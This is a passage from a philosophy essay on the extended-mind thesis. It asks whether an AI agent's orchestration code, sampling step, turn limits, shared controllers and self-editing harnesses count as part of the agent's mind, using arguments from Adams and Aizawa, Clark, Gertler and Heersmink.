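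Piredda (2017) gives the bluntest reply in *The Mark of the Cognitive and the Coupling-Constitution Fallacy*, saying that defenders should "bite the bullet" and accept the inference from coupling to constitution. She argues that once we stop assuming that a cognitive system ends at the skin, we need another way to find its limits, and that coupling, together with a minimal mark of the cognitive, is the best guide. On her view, anyone who calls the inference a fallacy is rejecting the point the theory was meant to defend. She answers the example of the nerve and the muscle by saying that neither is part of the other, but both are parts of one neuromuscular system.

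This position is consistent, but it doesn't usefully distinguish between parts of an agent, such as the sampling code and the spending limit. If the minimal mark is some form of information processing, which Piredda describes as a widely accepted requirement, every line of the program has it. Every line is also coupled to the rest. The spending limit would then belong to the cognitive system as much as the network does. The shop's test software might belong too, since it takes input from the agent and returns results.

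Clark and Chalmers said that calling cognition extended is more than a choice of words because it changes how scientists do their research. In their earlier work, Adams and Aizawa replied that redefining "cognitive" to mean "to do with birds" would also change how cognitive scientists work. So if we count whatever is coupled as cognitive, we need to show that the new category shares something important with what people already meant by thinking.

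Adams and Aizawa's view is empirical, so a single real case of thinking that extends into a tool would refute it. If they dismiss a proposed case as mere coupling, they assume what they need to prove. The charge of fallacy can defeat an argument for the case, but they can rule out the case itself only by examining the process. For line 6, that means asking what kind of process picking a token is.

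Other philosophers have tried to supply the missing premise:

- Kirchhoff (2014) relies on Menary's idea of rule-governed handling of outside things, known as cognitive integration. He argues that this resolves the fallacy, and that mechanistic explanation can supplement it. The idea suits an agent's tools, since a network has learned how to write commands correctly. It suits the orchestration code less well, because the network doesn't handle line 6 or the turn limit at all.
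- Adams and Maher, in *Cognitive Spread*, deny that the main argument for the extended mind commits the fallacy. (This is Zed Adams, not Fred.) They require a tightly coupled system to engage in meaningful activity for which the whole system takes responsibility. An agent that refuses to finish until it has checked its changes does something a little like this. But the refusal comes from a programmer's rule, and if the shop charges the wrong prices, people will hold the programmer or the shop responsible.

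### Content that nobody assigned

Adams and Aizawa admit that cognitive psychology has no well-established account of what makes a process cognitive. They propose that a cognitive process must involve non-derived content and must work in the right way. They defend these two necessary conditions against Clark and Menary in *The value of cognitivism in thinking about extended cognition* (2010).

Content is what something means or represents. It is derived when it comes from a convention or somebody's decision. A red light at a junction means "stop" because people agreed that it would. By contrast, nobody had to agree that a certain state of Inga's brain would be about the museum. In Adams and Aizawa's view, the address in Otto's notebook is not a belief, because the ink means 53rd Street only by the conventions of written English.

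The agent's turn counter fails this condition. When it reaches 7, the number stands for seven turns because a programmer chose to use it that way. The same line of code could count customers entering the shop. Comparing 7 with 20 involves no other content, so the comparison isn't cognitive by this standard.

Before we use this mark to separate the code from the network, we need to know whether the network's content is non-derived. Arguably it isn't, because the network learned from text that people wrote, its tokens are pieces of conventional language, and its developers chose what to train it for. If all its content is derived for these reasons, the network fails the same condition as the counter, and the mark excludes the whole agent. It then couldn't show that line 5 thinks and line 2 doesn't.

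Adams and Aizawa's remarks about people suggest an answer to that case. Clark had pointed out that when someone pictures two overlapping circles to represent two sets, the overlap gets its meaning from convention. Adams and Aizawa replied that the convention explains how the person came to have the image, not what gives it its content. Similarly, nobody could have pictured a car before people invented cars, but it doesn't follow that a mental image of a car gets its meaning from convention. So learning about editing from human writing doesn't by itself make the content of a network's internal states derived.

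They also argue that a convention can give meaning only to something people can pick out. A community can decide that a yellow flag will mean surrender, but not what a particular group of neurons will mean, because nobody can pick out the right group. Programmers likewise didn't assign meanings to a network's weights one by one. Researchers can now find some of the patterns that matter. Lindsey, for example, added the pattern for "bread" to a model's activity, but he had to discover what the pattern represented rather than decide it.

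This only removes one reason to call the network's content derived. Adams and Aizawa would still want a positive account of why its states mean anything. Of the theories they cite, Fred Dretske's requires a state to have the function of indicating something, while Ruth Millikan's requires a history of selection. Training looks somewhat like selection, since it keeps changes that improve the network's predictions. Whether that is enough is an open question, and the mark can separate the network from the counter only if it is.

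Even then, it wouldn't clearly settle the status of line 6. If the network's states have non-derived content, the scores may carry some of it to the sampling code. Adams and Aizawa also allow that a cognitive process may include elements that represent nothing, such as punctuation marks or brackets in an inner language, because of how these interact with elements that do. The end token is rather like a full stop. They also note that some states of a simple computing machine are not representations even if its total state is a cognitive one.

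They later added that a process with no non-derived content isn't cognitive. The result therefore depends on how we divide the agent into processes. If picking a token is a process of its own, the random draw and the arithmetic must include some non-derived content themselves. If it is a step in a larger process of scoring and picking, the network can supply that content, and line 6 only has to contribute to that process. Clark similarly argues that when Otto is reading the notebook, the process includes his brain and any non-derived content it has.

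Clark tests the condition by imagining a Martian who stores images of printed pages in his head and reads them later. The stored text has its meaning by convention, like Otto's notes, yet Clark thinks we would readily count it as part of the Martian's memory. An agent's context also stores text whose meaning is conventional. If the Martian's pages count as part of his memory, the conventional meaning of the text in the context is no reason to exclude the code that maintains it from the agent's mind.

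As Adams and Aizawa apply it, the second condition, that a process must work in the right way, could easily exclude the language model along with its code. They say that a program that held a conversation by looking up its replies in a gigantic table wouldn't be cognitive, however sensible the replies. They say the same of chess programs, because these search millions of positions while grandmasters consider very few. This is a strict standard, since they are comparing the programs' methods in detail with human ones.

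Piredda objects, much as Wheeler did with his imaginary patient, that this standard is too strict even for animals, whose memory might have a very different capacity from ours. A looser standard might admit the network, but anyone who adopts it to include the network can't then exclude the sampling code simply because it is unlike a brain.

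## Cases the criteria do not settle

The server that runs the test-repair agent has a power supply for the graphics chips that do the network's arithmetic, a driver that passes the arithmetic to the chips, and a scheduler that sets the order in which they handle different callers' requests. All three are present whenever the agent runs, the network relies on them without checking them, and removing any of them stops the agent. If these conditions are enough to make the loop controller part of an agent's mind, they seem to be enough for the power supply too.

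A theory that extends the mind beyond the head may count far too much as part of it, a problem philosophers call cognitive bloat. An essay in The Philosophers' Magazine gives the example of a traveller who uses a phone to find the airport. If the traveller and the phone together know the way, then it seems that the traveller, the phone, the cellular network, the satellites and a database of maps together know it too.

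Reliable availability already excludes an encyclopaedia that its owner never opens, but other cases are harder to exclude. In *Cognition and the Web*, Heersmink and Sutton report the philosopher David Ludwig's argument about Laura, who corrects one fact on a Wikipedia page, leaves another alone and later forgets which she corrected. She looks up both facts in the same way, and only their history differs. Ludwig therefore thinks a theory about what things currently do should drop the requirement of past endorsement. He concludes that without this requirement, the theory would credit people with an explosion of beliefs held on sites like Wikipedia.

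### Excluding the power supply

Ludwig's argument is about stored facts, but a power supply stores none. The table applies the four criteria to the server's parts and to two parts of the loop controller.

| Part | Parity | Reliable availability | Automatic endorsement | Two-way coupling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power supply | Fails, like metabolism | Met | Nothing to endorse | Doesn't shape the tokens |
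| Graphics driver | Probably fails | Met | Code uses its results unchecked | Carries the arithmetic without shaping it |
| Request scheduler | Depends on the description | Met | Nothing to endorse | Mostly affects timing |
| Bare loop (line 2) | Fails | Met by some loop or other | Nothing to endorse | Network can't change the count |
| Record of earlier turns (10, 13) | Passes as memory | Met by some code or other | Applies to the messages | Part of the link between calls |

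The availability criterion does not distinguish orchestration code from a power supply, because a power supply is more constantly available than any particular controller. Requiring a component to contain something the agent can endorse would exclude the power supply, but it would also exclude the bare loop and the token limit.

The removal test can't separate these parts either, but swapping a part is more informative than removing it. The agent produces the same tokens with a different make of power supply, and a new driver should change nothing beyond rounding errors. If the programmer replaces the code that appends every message with code that keeps only the latest one, though, the agent may well do something different on turn 4. The scheduler is less clear-cut, since a delay can decide whether an agent with a time limit finishes. But the swapping test also counts the shop's test software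 and the wording of the task as parts of the agent's mind, because changing either can change what the agent does.

The parity criterion handles these cases best. It excludes the power supply, because if the network generated its own electricity, we would compare that to digestion. The scheduler could pass under a coarse description, since dividing limited processing among competing demands sounds rather like attention. The loop controller's record of earlier turns passes, but the bare loop does not.

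Clark later added a requirement about a system's history, which *Superdupersizing the Mind* examines. When rain on his window sets the pace of his writing, he doesn't count the rain as part of his thinking, because it isn't part of a system "selected or maintained for the support of better cognizing". If engineers designed a robot that used drops of water to time its calculations, the drops could count as part of the robot's thinking.

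This requirement seems to correctly exclude the power supply, which could run other equipment, and include the loop controller, which somebody wrote to run an agent. But it would also include schedulers that companies write specifically for language models. *Superdupersizing the Mind* makes a similar point about lungs. Human breathing appears to have adapted to speech, and speech supports thought, so parts of the lungs might belong to the mind.

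The same work objects that an exact copy of the robot, formed by accident, would behave identically even though nobody had selected its drops for anything. So a mechanism's history can't explain what it does now, although explaining that was supposed to be the theory's strength. Similarly, a loop copied from a program that retries failed downloads would run the agent just as well as one written for it. Clark could reply that adopting the loop for the agent counts as selecting it, but then adopting a power supply might count too.

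### Gertler's demon

In *The Narrow Mind*, the philosopher Brie Gertler argues that the four original conditions admit things we should be very reluctant to count as part of anyone's mind. She imagines a demon who controls the thoughts of a woman named Elsa. He never sleeps, so he is always available. He puts beliefs directly into her mind, so she can access them easily, and she can't help accepting them. Gertler thinks the case also meets the past-endorsement condition if Elsa once mistook the demon for a virtuous creature and gave him a free hand with her beliefs. The demon would then count as part of Elsa's mind. Yet if Elsa reads Descartes and wonders whether a demon controls her thoughts, she is surely wondering about something outside herself.

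Gertler's example suggests that these conditions don't set a natural limit on extension, though she doesn't explicitly claim that extension has none. If even a hostile controller can meet them, it is hard to see how they would exclude anything with enough control over the thinker. Orchestration code resembles the demon more than the notebook in this respect, because the network can't block the token that line 7 adds to the reply.

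Clark and Chalmers could accept the result, as Gertler expects. They could also say that endorsement requires the ability to refuse. This would exclude the demon, but also line 7 and perhaps some of Inga's memories, since she can't choose to stop believing that she went to school.

Gertler's solution is to reject Clark and Chalmers's assumption that standing beliefs are mental states. In *Overextending the mind?* (2007), she defends a modified parity principle and agrees that the notebook is relevantly like stored memory, but concludes that neither belongs to the mind. She counts only occurrent states, the thoughts and experiences a person is having now, as mental. On her view, the notebook affects Otto's walk only by giving him the occurrent belief that the museum is on 53rd Street. Twin Otto would also walk to 53rd Street if he misread his notebook and formed that belief.

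Gertler's argument sets a firm limit, but a strange one for an AI agent. It would exclude not only a temperature stored in a settings file but also the network's weights between calls, because both are stored. It doesn't settle whether picking a token is part of an agent's thinking, because it concerns beliefs and desires and leaves out processing.

Clark and Chalmers object that a mere bundle of occurrent states would lack psychological continuity. Gertler replies that cars made in the same factory form a unified group because of their shared origin, although the factory is not itself a car. A loop controller could unify an agent's successive calls in the same way, much as it did on Chalmers's thread view.

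### A summary in place of the record

Bloat concerns things far from the network's work. Small changes to the test-repair agent produce unclear cases much closer to it.

Suppose that after turn 2, a routine replaces the earlier messages with "The discount test fails; see the pricing file" and discards the originals. The failure message had included the wrong result, 110, which was a good clue to the misplaced plus sign. The network has to run the test again to recover that number.

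The summary meets the availability criterion, but the details do not. *Extended Cognition and the Internet* (Smart, 2017) points out that a phone can be in someone's pocket while the online information it normally provides is unavailable, so access to the information matters rather than access to the device. Here the context is still available, but the figure of 110 is not.

If a routine keeps revising a summary, the parity verdict could change in either direction. Heersmink (2014), in *Dimensions of integration in embedded and extended cognitive systems*, observes that human memories blend and change as new information arrives, while written records stay fixed. The routine is therefore more like human memory than lines 10 and 13 are. But someone who thinks memory should preserve what happened could see the routine as damaging the agent's memory.

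It also matters whether the network itself writes the summary. If it does, the summary has something like past endorsement, and the coupling is closer because what the network keeps shapes its later input. If a fixed rule deletes all but the last few messages, the network has no such influence.

### A harness that agents rewrite

Seong and colleagues at Sylph.AI describe a system that rewrites an agent's harness. A worker agent attempts a task, and an evaluator agent checks its claims against the real state of the environment, then scores the attempt first on success and then on speed. An evolution agent reads the history of all attempts and edits the best harness found so far, including its prompts, tools, orchestration logic and sampling settings. The worker then starts again in a clean environment. Another agent can revise this whole procedure, including how many rounds it runs and when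 it stops. Seong and colleagues present the design without test results.

Applied to the test-repair agent, such a system might cut the cap of 20 turns to 8, since speed breaks ties. The verdict from parity stays the same, because the cap does the same job whoever sets it. The other criteria are more likely to change:

- Coupling becomes two-way, because the results of one run affect the cap and the cap affects the next run. But this exchange happens only once per run, not once per token.
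- Past endorsement becomes possible, since an agent chose the new cap for a reason.
- The agency problem becomes less severe, because a network's output now helps to determine which loop runs.

All of this assumes that the agent that edited the harness is the same subject as the worker that runs in it. They may use the same network, but the worker doesn't make the edit and may have no record of it. The worker can't see the new cap any more than it could see the old one. If it had authorised the edits in advance, it would be in much the same position as Elsa after she let the demon act as it chose.

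### A language model as controller

In some systems, language models do part of the controller's work. Seong and colleagues cite OpAgent, a 2026 system for navigating websites that combines a planner, a grounder, a reflector and a summariser. Judging by their names, these parts decide what to do, connect the plan to items on the page, review the outcome and condense it. Seong and colleagues report that the system achieved state-of-the-art results on WebArena, a benchmark of web tasks.

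Suppose the test-repair agent had a planner of this kind, which read each result and told the first network what to try next. If networks think at all, planning a repair would easily pass the parity test. But it would pass as the planner's thinking, and whether it is also part of the first network's thinking would remain open. The endorsement criterion would then apply too, because the planner could send a claim, such as "the bug is in the pricing file", and the first network could accept it or check it.

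A planner and a worker can be coupled much more closely than either is with a turn counter. Heersmink and Sutton describe a couple trying to remember the name of a show they saw on their honeymoon more than forty years earlier. The wife recalls that John Hanson was in it, which prompts the husband to say "Desert Song". A planner and a worker could find a bug in the same way, each supplying a clue the other lacked. We could then say that the pair found the bug, or that two thinkers helped each other find it.

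The planner also needs orchestration code of its own, so every question about the first network's code arises again for the planner's.

### One controller for many agents

A company may run fifty test-repair agents with one controller. If each agent has its own context and turn count, the agents share little except the program text. The controller executes line 13 separately for each agent, and sharing the controller need not change the result under any criterion, unless it is so busy that it becomes less available.

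Sharing a controller matters more when it keeps a common state. Suppose all fifty agents have a joint spending limit of $100. If one of them gets stuck and spends $60, the limit may stop another agent on turn 3 of a cheap repair. The stopped agent barely influenced the total that ended its run, so the coupling is much weaker than it would be if the agent had its own limit. A common store of notes would also make endorsement harder to judge, since an agent might rely on notes another agent had written.

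Gertler discusses a human version of this case. Otto and his twin Ingo both have Alzheimer's disease, share one notebook and trust each other's entries. If the notebook contains Otto's beliefs, it contains Ingo's too, and the two men share the same beliefs, not just beliefs with the same content. Gertler objects that this conflicts with the idea that each person has a kind of access to their own mind that others lack. Her objection may apply to the common store, which every agent can read equally well. It hardly applies to the loop, because no agent can read the loop.

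### A harness replaced in the middle of a task

Suppose that after turn 3, the company moves the repair to a new harness and copies the context across. The network receives the same text as before, so it could continue as if nothing had happened. But other state may be lost. Suppose the old harness had counted four identical tool requests and would have aborted at the fifth. If the new harness starts again from zero, the agent can make nine identical requests before the rule stops it.

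*Harness Engineering as Categorical Architecture* (Banu, 2026) gives some idea of what can survive a move. Banu's software translates a harness into the formats of five agent frameworks. Three kinds of built-in guarantee survived all five translations, even though two of the translations rearranged the harness's stages. Banu didn't test a move in the middle of a task or check whether the model behaved the same way after translation. The translated harness could be the same controller by a coarse standard, but not by a finer one.

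The availability criterion is harder to apply to a temporary replacement. In another of Gertler's examples, someone secretly swaps Otto's notebook for one that puts the museum on 51st Street, then returns the original after about an hour. Gertler says the substitute isn't there long enough for its contents to count as Otto's beliefs. If the new harness runs only turns 4 and 5, we might exclude it from the agent's mind for the same reason. But under Clark's wording of the parity principle, a process can be part of someone's thinking just for the time it lasts, and two turns are long enough for a controller to check an edit or reject a "finish".

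### Three sources of unclear verdicts

To find out why a verdict is unclear, we can settle one disputed matter by stipulation and see whether the answer becomes clear.

| Case | Stipulation that helps most | Source of the difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising routine | What counts as keeping a memory | No fixed grain of description |
| Self-edited harness | Whether the subject lasts for one run or many | No agreed subject |
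| Language model as controller | Whether the subject is one network or the whole system | No agreed subject |
| Shared controller | Whether the shared thing is stored information or control | A condition made for beliefs |
| Replaced harness | How long a process must last, and what makes it the same controller | A condition made for beliefs, and the grain of description |

Choosing a subject doesn't settle the case of the summarising routine, because we could still describe the routine as keeping what later steps need or as losing information about what happened. It counts as part of a memory process under the first description and as a fault under the second. The same dispute about grain arose over the parity principle.

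Whether a self-edited harness is part of the agent's mind depends on what we count as the agent. If the agent is the worker in a single run, someone else supplied its harness. If it is the system that persists through all the rounds, changing the cap after a slow attempt looks like learning from experience. Either choice gives a fairly clear answer, but the criteria give no basis for choosing. The answer for the planner also depends on whether we are asking about one network or the pair.

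Shared and replaced controllers are hard to classify partly because we apply ideas about beliefs to control. We can reasonably ask how long an entry must be in Otto's notebook before he believes it, or whether he and Ingo can share a belief. But a loop controller mostly performs operations, and an operation it performs on turn 4 is over by turn 5. If we ask only about processes, a brief or shared controller raises no special problem, although we still have to decide whether its operations are cognitive.

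### Measuring integration by degrees

Heersmink and Sutton think it is a mistake to look for a sharp boundary, because trust and availability come in degrees. They prefer to measure how closely a person and a resource are integrated along several dimensions. *Hallucinating with AI* (Osler, 2025) applies this approach to chatbots and quotes a list of eight dimensions. In the table, the network is the user of the resource. The self-edited controller is the kind Seong and colleagues describe, in which the same network does the work and edits the controller. The ratings are rough judgements.

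| Dimension | What it concerns | Fixed sampler (line 6) | Self-edited controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information flow | Whether information goes one way, there and back, or round in repeated cycles | High, though each token carries little | High, within and between runs |
| Accessibility | Whether information is there when needed | High for tokens, none for settings | Medium: open to editing only between runs |
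| Durability | Whether use is single, repeated or permanent | High | Medium: a version may last one round |
| Trust | Whether the user accepts what it gets | High for ordinary tokens | Medium: the system tests each version first |
| Transparency in use | Whether use requires attention | High | High in a run, low during editing |
| Ease of interpretation | Whether the user understands the information | High for tokens | High: the network can read code |
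| Personalization | Whether it suits one user or task | Low | High: fitted to one task |
| Transformation | Whether it changes the user's own abilities | Low during a run | Medium: new strategies, same weights |

Surprisingly, the fixed sampler rates at least as high as the self-edited controller on every criterion except personalization and transformation, mainly because the network can't produce text without it. A power supply would also rate high for durability and for needing no attention, though it would get nothing for information flow. A graphics driver, which handles all the network's numbers, would rate high for information flow as well.

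We can't add up the ratings to get a single result. Heersmink lists the dimensions in no order of importance and expects some to matter more in certain systems than in others. The dimensions also overlap; for example, something that is hard to reach is unlikely to be in lasting use.

A graded answer is more informative than a yes or no. It can show that replacing a harness mid-task makes the coupling less durable but barely changes the flow of information, or that a summary makes old details less accessible. Researchers could also vary one dimension and measure the effect, for instance by letting an agent read its turn limit and then letting it edit the limit as well. They would not need to agree first on what makes a process cognitive.

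The ratings describe a relation between a user and a resource, so they still depend on what counts as the user. If the user is the whole running system, line 6 is already one of its parts and there is no relation to rate. The ratings also don't show whether a highly integrated resource is part of the thinking or a very good aid to it. In *Mind and artifact*, Heersmink says that when the ratings are high, treating the user and the resource as one cognitive system is better for explanatory reasons. But a component can belong to a cognitive system without doing any of its thinking. Osler holds that cognition can be more or less distributed, but takes no position on whether the extended mind lies at the far end of that scale.

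This gap is partly deliberate. Heersmink explains that complementarity is not a rule that anything which complements the brain's processes is part of the mind. So many outside things do this that such a rule would bring back cognitive bloat. Without one, the approach avoids counting the power supply as part of anyone's mind, but it also can't count the sampling code, however high line 6 scores.
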